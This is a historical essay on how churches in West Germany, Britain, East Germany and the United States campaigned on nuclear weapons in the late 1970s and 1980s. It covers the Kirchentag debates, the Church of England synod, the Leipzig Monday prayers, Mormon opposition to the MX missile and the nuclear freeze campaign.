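Most of the pressure on the church's leaders came from its own members. In 1978 a group in Württemberg called Ohne Rüstung leben ("living without armaments") began asking Christians to sign a declaration that they were ready to live without military protection. Only 24,300 people had signed by November 1983, but the campaign worried some prominent Protestants enough that they founded a rival, Sicherung des Friedens ("securing peace"). Its founders argued that the Sermon on the Mount, in which Jesus tells his followers to love their enemies, was not a law obliging Christians to stand by during a murder.

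The dispute reached a national audience in June 1981 at the Kirchentag, a large Protestant lay assembly, in Hamburg. The organisers had replaced their planned motto, "Blessed are the peacemakers", with "Fear not". Some of those preparing a peace march found this cynical and chose their own motto, "Be afraid: nuclear death threatens us all". Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, a Social Democrat who had pushed for NATO's 1979 decision, argued with his critics there on live television.

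Schmidt had told an interviewer that spring that if everyone had preached disarmament in Stalin's time, Soviet divisions would now stand on the Rhine or even on Crete. He relied on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between an ethic of conviction, which judges an act by its motive, and an ethic of responsibility, which judges it by its foreseeable results. Schmidt thought pacifists mistook pure motives for success. The theologian Eduard Tödt replied at the Kirchentag that Jesus had not asked for a stupid love of enemies that ignores consequences.

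Tödt accepted Schmidt's test in his reply, so the churches needed a policy that could pass it. Many Christian groups settled on "common security", the idea that in the nuclear age a country can be safe only if its opponent feels safe too. The Social Democrat Egon Bahr had developed the idea after consulting von Weizsäcker. It suited the Christian groups because they could discuss it with politicians and allies who had no interest in the Bible.

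The peace service federation AGDF and Action Reconciliation, both mainly Protestant, called the Bonn rally of 10 October 1981. Action Reconciliation had since the late 1950s sent young Germans to work in countries that Nazi Germany had attacked. About 300,000 people came to the rally, the most at any demonstration in West Germany up to then, according to AGDF's *40 Jahre Hofgarten-Demonstration* (2021). Communists took part, but the organisers' record probably made it harder to dismiss the rally as a Communist front. One speaker, Erhard Eppler, sat on the executive of Chancellor Schmidt's Social Democratic Party and criticised Schmidt's support for the missiles, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Eppler was also a leading figure in the Kirchentag and presided over it in 1983. Like the Dutch campaigners, West German Protestants had direct ties to a governing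 party, but theirs were to the Social Democrats, who lost office in 1982.

### "No without any yes"

In June 1982 the leaders of the Reformed Alliance, an association of Calvinist churches and congregations, rejected the Heidelberg compromise and called for a "no without any yes" to weapons of mass destruction. They declared nuclear weapons a *status confessionis*, a question on which Christians cannot agree to differ because the wrong answer denies the gospel. The term had great force in Germany. According to the American Christian magazine Sojourners, the Confessing Church had invoked it in 1934 to refuse any loyalty to Nazi ideology.

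If they were right, a Protestant who supported deterrence was unfaithful to Christ as well as mistaken about strategy. Lutheran leaders and the EKD's council objected strongly, though the church did not split. A year later, campaigners at the Kirchentag in Hanover sold 90,000 purple scarves with a slogan based on the Reformed phrase. Two bishops from Lower Saxony stayed away. One of them, Joachim Heubach, complained that once again anyone who did not march along would have to stand aside. By then, both sides were using the memory of the Nazi years against each other.

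The declaration helped the movement. At a joint meeting in March 1983, Catholic and Protestant peace groups adopted the Reformed phrase as a common demand. But the declaration also hurt the movement's chances with the church leadership, because the EKD's leaders could not move towards the campaigners' position without condemning the rest of their members.

Catholics also disagreed among themselves. Their main lay committee defended deterrence, while Pax Christi and the Catholic youth federation opposed the missiles. The bishops' letter of April 1983 was often closer to the peace groups than to the committee. The best-known Catholic critic was Franz Alt, a television journalist and member of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), whose book on the politics of the Sermon on the Mount had sold 237,000 copies by that summer. Helmut Kohl, the CDU leader who had replaced Schmidt as chancellor in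 October 1982, had to answer Alt's questions on television.

### The Bundestag votes

None of this divided the CDU as the missiles had divided the Dutch Christian Democrats. Kohl governed with the CDU's Bavarian sister party and the small liberal FDP, and in March 1983 the three parties had won a majority of 60 seats, according to the totals in Wikipedia's *1983 West German federal election*. Kohl would still have won the missile vote if twenty of their deputies had voted with the opposition. In the final debate on 22 November, a Green deputy praised the FDP's Feldmann as the only person in the governing parties to say openly that the new weapons increased the danger of war. The government won by about 60 votes.

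The Social Democrats had changed their minds about the missiles, but they were now in opposition. *Zwischen Staat und Straße* (Hansen 2012) describes the missile dispute as a catalyst that made the party rethink its basic positions. In October 1983 the party's chairman, Willy Brandt, told a huge crowd in Bonn that powerful people cared more about deploying American missiles than about removing Soviet ones. He asked why nobody at the Geneva talks had taken the Soviets at their word (Brandt 1983, *Rede Willy Brandt 22.10.1983*). A party congress rejected deployment almost unanimously the weekend before the vote. Hans Apel, Schmidt's former defence minister, said he would abstain on his own party's motion because refusing the missiles would not sway the Soviet Union. When he quoted the party's 1982 declaration of support for the alliance, a heckler shouted that this was long ago.

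Church members such as Eppler certainly contributed to the Social Democrats' turn against the missiles. The party's loss of office may have mattered more, because it no longer had to answer to Washington, and its leaders' public complaints were mostly about how the Americans negotiated. The evidence of church influence would be stronger if the party had turned against the missiles while still in government.

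Religion came up repeatedly in the debate itself. A Green deputy who had taught religion in schools read out a statement from fellow teachers that repeated the Reformed "no". According to the Bundestag's minutes, the Protestant theologian Antje Vollmer, also a Green, said her church's leaders had left the deputies on their own by not rejecting the missiles as clearly as the East German churches had. A clearer statement from them would probably not have swayed the majority. The day before, Kohl had told the house not to confuse the promise of paradise with earthly reality.

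Another Green speaker, Jürgen Reents, cited surveys in which most West Germans opposed deployment and 79 percent wanted the people consulted first. A Christian Democrat told him to look at the "study" of 6 March, meaning the election held that day. Voters who disliked the missiles had still elected a government committed to deploying them, as Dutch voters would in 1986.

### The Church and the Bomb

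Margaret Thatcher's position was even safer than Kohl's. The Conservatives governed Britain alone, so a church had no coalition partner to win over. The Church of England was also more closely tied to the state than any German church. The monarch was its supreme governor, the prime minister had a say in choosing its bishops, and 26 of them sat in the House of Lords. The Spectator (1983) reported that the February 1983 synod that debated nuclear weapons also spent time on a motion about the church's "close connection" with the royal family.

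The church's Board for Social Responsibility had appointed a working party under John Austin Baker, the bishop of Salisbury. Its 1982 report, *The Church and the Bomb*, advised Britain to give up its own nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, and to remove American ones from its territory. The defence minister Peter Blaker told Parliament that he welcomed the church's part in the debate but that this advice would undermine deterrence and give Moscow less reason to negotiate (Hansard (1982)). The Church Times reported that Thatcher was "angered and disturbed".

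On 10 February 1983 the General Synod, the Church of England's governing assembly, overwhelmingly rejected unilateral disarmament. Robert Runcie, the archbishop of Canterbury, had warned that a move towards unilateral disarmament would undermine the arms talks then under way and have a "traumatic effect" on NATO, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Church of England rejects unilateral A-disarmament* (1983). The synod preferred a motion from Graham Leonard, the bishop of London, which accepted the government's duty to deter attack. It then amended the motion to declare that even a small first use of nuclear weapons could never be morally justified, and to ask all countries to renounce first use.

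The second vote was more radical than it looked, because NATO relied on the threat of first use to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. The Church of England's *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) points out that the synod left open how the alliance should make up for losing that threat. But the declaration against first use did not tell the government which weapons to scrap, and the synod explicitly said that deciding defence strategy was not the church's task.

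That distinction explains much of the working party's defeat. Its advice combined a moral judgment, which many members shared, with a forecast that British disarmament would do more good than harm. Bishops are not trained to make that forecast, and Runcie and the government both predicted the opposite. Members also had an alternative that let them protest against nuclear war without taking responsibility for a gap in the country's defences. The church's place in the state probably made them more cautious, and at least one Conservative MP, John Selwyn Gummer, spoke in the debate.

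Theology seems to have played little part in the debate. In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, written that spring, Baker (1983) calculated that at most 8.5 percent of the words spoken were about theology or Christian ethics, and that the archbishop of York had supplied almost a third of those. He also answered Leonard, who had complained that the report applied just war principles in the form they took before modern weapons. Baker thought people used this kind of argument to talk themselves out of a rule. If the principle is only that a just side must be able to match its enemy's force, he argued, it doesn't forbid any weapon the enemy already has.

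Baker himself argued that force can restrain evil but never defeat it, so a government should use as little as possible. He wrote that the small British and French arsenals proved a nuclear deterrent does not have to equal the other side's, so NATO could safely cut its own without waiting for a treaty. This is a sensible case for cutting NATO's stockpile, but an awkward one for the chairman of a working party that wanted Britain to scrap its arsenal, because it implies that the British arsenal was an effective deterrent.

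Thatcher called the synod's debate "marvellous". The vote against first use did not change NATO's strategy, and Britain went ahead with the cruise missiles and its new Trident submarines.

### A priest at the head of CND

Britain's best-known religious campaigner, Bruce Kent, was a Catholic priest and therefore outside the established church. He became general secretary of CND in 1980, when it was a small remnant of the disarmament movement that Canon Collins had led. CND's national membership grew from a few thousand to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. Its Christian section was reorganised in 1981 with its own members and newsletter.

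Kent was a calm and witty speaker, and because he was a priest, it was hard to portray CND as extremist, though some Conservatives tried. But CND would have grown quickly under almost anyone. The government had announced the cruise missiles and Trident and was publishing advice on surviving a nuclear attack at home, which frightened many people who had never heard of Kent. His superior, Cardinal Basil Hume, let him keep the post despite complaints from politicians and public criticism from the Vatican's envoy in London. Kent left the active priesthood in 1987, with an election approaching, because he could no longer combine it with his political work.

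CND's closest ally was the Labour Party, which promised in 1983 to give up British nuclear weapons and lost that June's election badly. Labour had also split and had an unpopular leader, so the defeat was not simply a rejection of disarmament. But it kept the only large party willing to carry out CND's demand out of power, and Labour dropped the policy well before it returned to government in 1997.

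### East Germany: a badge and an appeal

In East Germany the Communist party controlled the press, the unions and the youth organisations. The Protestant churches were the largest institution it did not run. In 1978 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, reached an understanding with them that gave them some freedom as long as they did not act as an opposition. The churches had already won one real change in military policy. Since 1964 conscripts who refused to carry weapons could serve in unarmed construction units, a choice that no other country in the Soviet bloc offered.

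In 1981 a youth pastor in Saxony, Harald Bretschneider, had a cloth badge made for the churches' annual ten days of prayer for peace. It showed a man beating a sword into a ploughshare, an image from the prophet Micah. The design came from a statue that the Soviet Union had given to the UN, so the authorities could hardly call it anti-Soviet. Printing on fabric needed no official permit. Young people sewed about 100,000 of the badges onto their jackets. The police began making them cut the badges off, and schools and universities punished some who refused. A few wore their jackets with the hole left showing. The church leadership eventually stopped distributing the badge to avoid further trouble.

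The churches were more uneasy about open politics. In January 1982 the East Berlin pastor Rainer Eppelmann and the dissident chemist Robert Havemann published the Berlin Appeal, which called for nuclear weapons and foreign troops to be withdrawn from both German states. Eppelmann's church advised people not to sign it. But when the police arrested him, church leaders intervened and he was released within days, while someone without church support could expect much worse treatment.

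Other activists complained of being punished for their opinions. In German History in Documents and Images' *Christliche Friedensbewegung in der DDR* (1983), they quote an approved writer who had praised a meeting for letting citizens "think aloud", and add that they seldom get the chance themselves. They also protested that the state's use of its law against hostile agitation violated its constitution. Although the government did not want a peace movement at home, it wanted one in the West, and the ruling party's journal, *Neuer Weg* (1983), condemned the Bundestag for approving the American missiles.

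The East German churches influenced Christians across the border. Wiechmann finds that they were the first to reject the "spirit, logic and practice of deterrence", and West German groups adopted the phrase. But there is no sign that the churches affected the Soviet decision to send new missiles to East Germany. Even Honecker, the East German leader, had no authority over that decision.

### The Monday prayers in Leipzig

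From 1982 the Church of St Nicholas in Leipzig held prayers for peace every Monday at five o'clock. For years few people came. Under its pastor, Christian Führer, the church was open to anyone, and by the late 1980s the congregation included environmentalists, human rights groups and people who had applied to leave the country. But in 1988 Leipzig's church authorities, under pressure from the state, stopped the activist groups from running the services, and the groups spoke to people outside the church instead.

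In September 1989, as thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary's newly opened border, the Monday prayers began to end in demonstrations. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched around the city centre, calling for "no violence". The security forces had prepared to break up the march but did not, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

The prayers were only one cause of the revolution. Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to use Soviet troops to save the East German government, which was close to bankruptcy, and most of the marchers were not regular churchgoers. Two days earlier, about 15,000 people had demonstrated in the smaller town of Plauen after anonymous leaflets appeared there. But the prayers made it easier to organise protests under a dictatorship. Nobody had to announce an illegal protest, because everyone knew where to go on a Monday evening, and the police found it awkward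 to ban a church service. The groups had also practised nonviolence there, which gave nervous officers less excuse to shoot. Even in Plauen, a Protestant superintendent persuaded the authorities and the crowd to avoid a clash.

By then the superpowers were scrapping their missiles under the INF Treaty, and the Leipzig crowds were demanding free elections and the right to travel. In April 1990, after East Germany's first free election, Eppelmann became its minister for disarmament and defence. He held the post until reunification that October.

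## Two American cases of 1981: the MX missile in Utah and the Pantex bomb plant

Churches in West Germany and Britain protested against American missiles, but governments with safe majorities accepted them anyway. In May 1981 the leaders of Utah's largest church, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons), objected to a plan to hide MX missiles in Utah and Nevada. President Reagan cancelled the plan five months later. In August 1981 a Catholic bishop in Texas urged workers at the Pantex plant, which assembled American nuclear warheads, to quit their jobs, but hardly any did.

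### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

In the late 1970s the Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy its Minuteman missiles in their silos. It wanted a larger missile, the MX, that the Soviets could not find. The Deseret News' *How the MX missile fits into the U.S. defense strategy* (1980), a special report in a newspaper that the Mormon church owns, explained President Carter's plan. Each of 200 missiles would have its own loop of road, or "racetrack", with 23 concrete and steel shelters around it, and a transporter would move the missile among them in secret. The shelters would stand about 7,000 feet apart, so that one warhead could not destroy two of them. At two warheads per shelter, the Soviets would need 46 to be sure of destroying one missile, which carried ten warheads. Attacking the whole system would take 9,200, and they had about 6,000.

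The plan would work only if the Soviets did not build many more warheads. The SALT II treaty would have limited them, but the Senate seemed unlikely to approve it. Without the treaty, the Soviets could keep adding warheads and the Air Force could keep adding shelters, at roughly equal cost. Critics also thought the Soviets would find a way to detect which shelters held missiles. Others worried more about the missile's accuracy. It could probably hit within 300 feet of a target, close enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and that threat might tempt Soviet leaders to fire first in a crisis.

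The Air Force put the cost at $33.8 billion in 1980 prices, and the General Accounting Office at $56 billion or more with inflation. The system would not be ready until 1989, although the Pentagon expected the Minuteman missiles to become vulnerable by 1982 or 1983.

### Opposition before the church spoke

The Air Force chose the Great Basin desert because the federal government owned much of the land and few people lived there. According to *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* (van Frank 2012), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told residents he was sorry that "someone has to be the bull's-eye, but you're it!" Many residents already distrusted the military. A Deseret News editorial recalled official assurances that fallout from nuclear tests was harmless, and the military's years of denying that its nerve gas had killed 6,000 sheep in Utah.

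The MX had an unusual mix of opponents. Ranchers who feared losing their water and grazing land worked with the Sierra Club and peace groups, and the Western Shoshone claimed much of the Nevada land under an 1863 treaty. But some towns wanted the money. The city council of Milford, Utah, voted in January 1980 to encourage the Air Force to build one of the main bases nearby, according to Bradley's *The MX Missile Project*. At a town meeting the next month, one resident complained that young people had to leave Milford to find work, while a cattle company's spokesman said the missiles would put it out of business.

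Opinion in Utah quickly turned against the plan. In October 1979, 69 percent of Utahns told a Salt Lake Tribune poll that the plan did not personally bother them. By February 1980 another poll found 55 percent opposed, and in March a Deseret News poll found 60 percent opposed and 32 percent in favour. Among Mormons in the March poll, 61 percent were opposed. The October poll asked a different question, so the change was probably smaller than it looks, but a clear majority of both Utahns and Mormons opposed the plan more than a year before the church's leaders did.

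Later accounts tend to miss that most Mormons already opposed the MX before the church spoke against it. Cox (2022), in *The Orchid and the Missile*, recalls that most favoured the missile until then, but he was a graduate student in Massachusetts at the time. The Salt Lake Tribune's *When top LDS Church leaders say jump, do members really just respond*, published in 2025, credits the church with turning public opinion against the missile. The church may well have hardened existing opposition. In March 1980 only 27 percent of Mormons were strongly opposed, and the largest group, 34 percent, were "somewhat" opposed. Those who were somewhat opposed might have accepted the missiles if the president had told them that the country's safety required it.

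Utah's senators, Jake Garn and Orrin Hatch, were also shifting toward alternatives to the racetrack. Both were Mormons and Republicans who strongly supported defence spending. In April 1980 Garn still wanted an MX-type missile but said the racetrack was "probably dead". He preferred a simpler system of silos, with trucks moving the missiles between them, and hoped to cut Utah's share of the missiles from 35 percent to 25 percent or less. Hatch toured three of the affected counties and reported that 95 percent of the people he met would accept a reasonable alternative to the racetrack in the same area. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980) records that in May both men attended a hearing on other ways to base the missile, along with Paul Laxalt of Nevada.

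### The First Presidency's statement

On 5 May 1981 the church's president, Spencer Kimball, and his two counsellors issued a statement on the MX, which FAIR's *What was the MX Missile System?* reprints in full. They began by deploring the arms race and its "vast arsenals of nuclear weaponry", but most of their reasons concerned the region. Concentrating the missiles there might invite an attack, in which the region's people would bear a "highly disproportionate share of the burden". Construction would use scarce water, damage a fragile ecology and bring in tens of thousands of temporary workers. They also warned that, with billions of dollars at stake, there would be much talk playing down these problems.

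In the best-known passage, near the end, the church's leaders said its founders had come west to set up a base for carrying "the gospel of peace" to the world, and called it ironic to build a weapon there that could destroy much of civilisation. They closed by asking the government to find "viable alternatives" that would protect the country sooner and with fewer hazards.

They did not ask the United States to disarm, or even to give up the missile. This made it easy for their members to agree, since 72.5 percent of Utahns wanted higher defence spending. It also exposed them to criticism. The New York Times called the statement "an oddly selective summons to national morality", according to Today in Mormon History's *40 years ago today* (2021). The leaders had anticipated this by writing that they would object to such a concentration anywhere in the country. Kimball had also disliked the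 arms race since before the plan, and in 1976 he had called Americans "a warlike people" who put their trust in "gods of stone and steel". But the newspaper had a point, because the statement did not mention that two Utah companies, Thiokol and Hercules, were developing rocket stages for the MX.

As Time's *Mormon leaders protest* pointed out, the leaders did not present the statement as a revelation, so Mormons could disagree with it without rejecting their faith, though disagreeing was still uncomfortable. *In the nation of promises* (Jones, 2019), a history of Mormon political thought, quotes a 1979 article by N. Eldon Tanner, one of the counsellors, which ended: "When the prophet speaks the debate is over." Tanner was writing while the church campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. Later that year, local leaders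 excommunicated Sonia Johnson, who had publicly fought that campaign.

About 70 percent of Utah's people were Mormon, as were the governor, Scott Matheson, and all four of its members of Congress. Matheson, a Democrat who already opposed the plan, told Time that it would be "pretty tough for the President to ignore this". The historian William Appleman Williams advised radicals to study the Mormons and wrote in The Nation that the left had created nothing to match the "concentrated force" of their opposition, according to Today in Mormon History's *35 years ago today* (2016).

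### Why Reagan cancelled the plan

On 2 October 1981 Reagan dropped the mobile system. The church got the alternative it wanted, but the Pentagon kept its new missile, which carried ten warheads. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming, and the missile stayed in service until 2005, according to the Utah State Archives' *MX Missile Records*.

Schweikart (2021), in *Activists Oppose Deployment of the MX Missile*, doubts that protest of any kind mattered much. He argues that the shelters were vulnerable to a concentrated attack, that new submarines, bombers and cruise missiles had made them less necessary, and that Reagan did not want to spend billions on them. He thinks the government would probably have rejected the shelters even if everyone in Utah and Nevada had wanted them. He gets some of the history wrong, such as saying that the Senate approved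 SALT II in 1972, but critics had raised the same technical doubts well before the church spoke, and Reagan had never been keen on Carter's plan.

This argument explains Reagan's dislike of the shelters better than it explains where he put the missiles. The Air Force had wanted to move them around because it thought fixed silos were no longer safe, yet Reagan put them in fixed silos. If his main concern had been whether the missiles would survive an attack, he would have needed somewhere else to hide them. Cost must have mattered a good deal, and local politics probably did too.

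The most important local politician may have been Laxalt, a close friend of Reagan's who had chaired his presidential campaign. Reagan met both Laxalt and Garn before announcing his decision. Only 8 percent of Nevadans were Mormons, so Laxalt had little reason to fear the church, and he had criticised the choice of Nevada early on. Garn was more exposed to the church's influence. Today in Mormon History claims that he and Hatch reversed themselves immediately after the statement, from ardent support to "leading the fight to keep MX out of Utah". This exaggerates the change in Garn, who had written off the racetrack a year earlier. But in 1980 Garn and Hatch were still willing to have some of the missiles in Utah in a different arrangement, which would have been very hard to defend after May 1981.

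The church's most likely contribution was therefore to rule out a compromise in Utah, such as a smaller version with fewer shelters, which might have satisfied people who were only mildly opposed. The government had not yet abandoned the region when the church's statement appeared. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, was calling the missile "vital" and asking only where to put it, and Air Force planners continued to work on the project through the summer. Even Schweikart concedes that the church also made it harder to portray the opponents as cranks or as soft on defence. According to a summary of an interview on Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, Edwin Firmage, a Mormon law professor who campaigned against the MX, says that opposition from such a conservative state surprised the Air Force.

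Firmage went further in an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, saying that moral and spiritual reasons came to matter most in defeating the plan. They certainly mattered to him, since he at first opposed only the shelters but later opposed the missile itself. The government still built the missile, so the moral objection to it did not persuade Reagan.

In August 1981 ranchers' associations also sued the Interior Department for cooperating with the Air Force. Cox, a botanist who had just joined Matheson's MX office, checked the Air Force's fourteen-volume, $45 million environmental study. He found that it recorded spring-flowering plants in February, when a nearby weather station reported a metre of snow, and that the planners had put one shelter on top of a school. Matheson told the Pentagon that the study broke federal environmental law and needed rewriting, which would probably have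 taken two years. Cox plays up his own part, but such a delay would have given an impatient administration another reason to look elsewhere.

In October 2025, some of the same activists wrote to the church's new president, Dallin Oaks, urging him to condemn the Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman. The church had not replied by mid-November, according to the Salt Lake Tribune. Engineers are developing the Sentinel partly in Utah, but its silos will be in other states. Utah therefore gets some of the jobs without becoming the main target, and most of the arguments in the 1981 statement do not apply.

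### The bishop of Amarillo

Leroy Matthiesen became bishop of Amarillo, in northern Texas, in 1980. His diocese included Pantex, the plant where about 2,400 people did the final assembly of American nuclear warheads. When Reagan decided in August 1981 to build and stockpile neutron bombs, Matthiesen published a statement opposing the decision, and the Texas Observer printed it in full. Most of the statement protested against the arms race in general, but one sentence urged anyone who helped to make or store the bombs to think about what the work meant, "to resign from such activities" and to find a peaceful job.

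Matthiesen thought he was the first American Catholic bishop to raise the matter with weapons workers, and his appeal is an early precedent for asking AI company staff to resign. He knew the appeal would be unpopular in a conservative and patriotic area, but the first few letters he received were supportive.

By early September there were no reports of anyone quitting. Matthiesen said he had mainly wanted to make people conscious of the issue, and that it was amazing how they had "begun to live with the unlivable". He also set up a Solidarity Peace Fund for workers who wanted to leave, and gave $10,000 to Catholic Family Services, a local charity that offered job counselling. By February 1982 the charity had received several calls from Pantex employees interested in other work, according to *Charity continues job counseling*, a news agency report in the Texas student newspaper The Battalion.

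Many more Pantex workers wanted to punish the bishop but could not easily do so directly, so they cancelled their donations to the United Way, which raised money for many local charities, including Catholic Family Services. The United Way's money did not pay for the counselling, but it supported several of the charity's other programmes. The United Way appointed a committee to examine its relationship with the charity. Matthiesen had asked people to risk their wages for his principles, but the first to face a loss were the charity's clients, who had no part in the dispute. Within days the charity's board returned the $10,000, hoping to settle the matter. The charity continued to counsel Pantex workers, on the grounds that it offered the same service to everyone.

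Pantex kept its workforce and is still where the United States assembles its warheads. But the appeal helped show other Catholics that a bishop could speak directly to people in the weapons industry, while the American bishops were starting work on their national letter.

### The archbishop who withheld his taxes

Raymond Hunthausen was the archbishop of Seattle, across Puget Sound from Bangor, where the Navy was preparing a base for its new Trident submarines. In June 1981 he called Trident "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound" and suggested that Christians refuse to pay half of their income tax. The following January he announced that he would withhold half of his own, so unlike Matthiesen, he was prepared to do what he asked of others.

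The protest did not stop the submarines, the first of which arrived at Bangor that August, and the tax authorities collected the money from Hunthausen's wages. He faced more serious consequences within the Church. In 1983 the Vatican sent another archbishop to investigate how he ran his archdiocese, and it later gave an auxiliary bishop control over several areas of his work. The official complaints included his handling of worship, marriage annulments and ministry to gay Catholics. Many of his supporters suspected that the real cause was his campaign against nuclear weapons. The Vatican denied this, and restored his authority in 1987 after a commission of American bishops reviewed the case.

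He had been controversial among conservative Catholics for several reasons, so the suspicion is hard to test. But other bishops would have learned from the investigation that a prominent campaigner could expect close scrutiny of everything else he did.

### Local interests and jobs

People in Amarillo were willing to oppose a nuclear weapon. The Air Force was also considering their part of Texas for the MX, and Matthiesen said that every witness at the local hearings had objected to it, though he noticed that none had raised the moral issue. They judged the missile, which threatened their land, very differently from Pantex, which paid their wages. Milford's council had reasoned similarly when it asked for a base.

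The two churches also differed in local strength. Mormons were a large majority in Utah, so no senator could expect to win an election there if they opposed him. Catholics were a small minority around Amarillo, where most people were Protestants, so a politician lost little by ignoring their bishop.

The Mormon leaders were also easier to satisfy than Matthiesen. Reagan could cancel the shelters, save money and keep the missile, but he would have had to stop building warheads to give Matthiesen what he wanted.

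Matthiesen's request was also much harder to follow. Utahns who agreed with Kimball could tell a pollster or a senator without risk, along with hundreds of thousands of others, while a Pantex worker who agreed with Matthiesen had to act alone and give up a salary, knowing that the plant could hire someone else. The $10,000 came to about four dollars per employee. Even if only ten people had left and shared it, $1,000 each would not have supported a family for long.

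The Mormon leaders had far more authority over their members than Matthiesen had over the workers at Pantex, but they never asked anyone at Thiokol or Hercules to stop building the missile. It is therefore unclear whether such a request from them would have been any more successful than his.

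## Churches, the nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty, 1979–1987

The organisers of the nuclear freeze campaign wanted to stop the whole arms race, whereas the Mormon leaders had asked the government to base one missile elsewhere. Voters could support a freeze without personal sacrifice, unlike the workers whom Matthiesen had asked to give up their jobs. Religious groups helped to launch the campaign and gave it much of its local reach. Other believers, including President Reagan, opposed it because they thought it endangered the country.

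### Forsberg's "Call"

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, was looking for a goal that America's scattered peace groups could share. Some of these groups already wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. These included the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee, the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, and Clergy and Laity Concerned, which religious leaders had formed to oppose the Vietnam War. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told activists in December that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". In April 1980 these three groups and Forsberg's institute published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

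Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general public, and to leave elections until last, but some supporters did not wait. Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, had proposed a similar freeze in 1979 as an amendment to SALT II. According to *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again*, an article in the magazine Sojourners by veterans of the movement, a former Hatfield aide worked for the magazine, and its editor, Jim Wallis, passed the proposal to Randy Kehler, an activist in western Massachusetts. The magazine has a stake in this story, but Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House papers, also traces Kehler's interest to Hatfield's amendment.

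Kehler and other activists put a nuclear freeze proposal on the local ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including 30 of the 33 that voted for Reagan the same day.

### A demand aimed at both sides

Americans who distrusted Moscow could still sign a freeze petition, because the freeze would apply to both superpowers. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, cites polls in which 85 percent thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy and 82 percent opposed disarming alone, yet over 80 percent wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons.

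The demand for a freeze was also easy to explain, unlike the limits in SALT II, which few voters could have described. Forsberg combined frightening facts about nuclear war with a modest first step so that people would have "something to work for".

This made the freeze attractive to divided churches. Newlin, writing about Protestants and the freeze at the time, argued that it was the one option both conservative and liberal church members could support. A church assembly could endorse a freeze without condemning deterrence, which West Germany's Protestant leaders had avoided doing.

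Wittner reports that in five polls taken in 1983, an average of 72 percent supported the freeze and 20 percent opposed it, almost the same as the year before. Forsberg had chosen a demand that most Americans supported, but these figures are poor evidence that churches or anyone else had changed people's minds. According to research that Kemper cites, American opinion on nuclear weapons and war hardly changed between the Second World War and the end of the 1980s. Support for the freeze also depended on both sides joining, inspectors being able to verify it, and the two arsenals being roughly equal to begin with. Reagan could therefore attack the freeze without defending the arms race, by saying that the Soviets would cheat or that they were already ahead.

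### What the churches supplied

By Wittner's account, all the major American religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations came to support the freeze. They included the National Council of Churches, the Methodists, Presbyterians, Episcopalians and Lutherans, and the Synagogue Council of America. Wittner also lists the Catholic Church, though the bishops' letter of 1983 asked for a halt to testing, production and deployment without endorsing the resolution then before Congress. The Presbyterian General Assembly named the freeze its top non-church issue for the 1980s, according to Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*

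Local congregations probably helped the campaign more than endorsements like these, which made it look respectable. In California, a couple named Jo and Nick Seidita began the campaign in December 1980 by organising among fellow Unitarian Universalists, then visited other churches and organisations. By the following August, 84 groups supported them. The campaign eventually collected more than 700,000 signatures, about twice the number it needed to get on the ballot.

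The campaign then relied less on such networks. Harold Willens, a millionaire and Democratic donor, took charge and ran it like a business, and it spent about $2 million on advertising. One activist complained that the money had not built the kind of local network that could produce a hundred letters at short notice.

A leaked document from early 1983 suggests that churches did some of the national freeze campaign's lobbying, but a minority of it. It assigned members of Congress to lobbyists from about 20 organisations, including Baptist, Quaker and Unitarian bodies and the United Church of Christ. Most of the others were secular, such as Greenpeace, Common Cause, SANE and groups of doctors and scientists. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly sent the list to senators as proof that the freeze was a "professionally-orchestrated effort", according to the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze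 (1 of 16)*, a file from a White House aide.

### Ballots, a march and a resolution

In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze voted for it. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It lost only in Arizona and three of the localities. More than 18 million people voted, and Sojourners puts the share in favour at 60 percent.

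That is a clear majority but well below 72 percent, and the vote in California was only 52 to 48. Reagan had said there in July that a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail", and the actor Charlton Heston appeared in advertisements against it. Some of the support for the freeze was evidently soft.

Hatfield and the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy introduced a freeze resolution in Congress in March 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, with 278 votes, after debating for more than 40 hours and adding several amendments that weakened it. The resolution was not binding, and it let the American and Soviet governments decide when and how to freeze. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar text that autumn.

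### Reagan and the evangelicals

On 8 March 1983, while the House was preparing to debate the freeze, Reagan spoke to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida. The Center for History and New Media, a university institute that reprints part of the speech, says Reagan gave it to dissuade clergy from supporting the freeze. Zakheim notes in *Winning the Cold War* that a crucial vote on the MX missile was due in May.

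Reagan's *"Evil Empire" Speech* (1983) contains a fairly detailed case against the freeze. He said that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military buildup, leave ageing American forces vulnerable and be "virtually impossible to verify". He also said it would remove any Soviet reason to negotiate seriously in Geneva, where he was proposing to cut arsenals, not just freeze them. He then made a religious argument, warning the ministers in his audience against "the temptation of pride", by which he meant declaring themselves above the conflict and calling both sides equally at fault.

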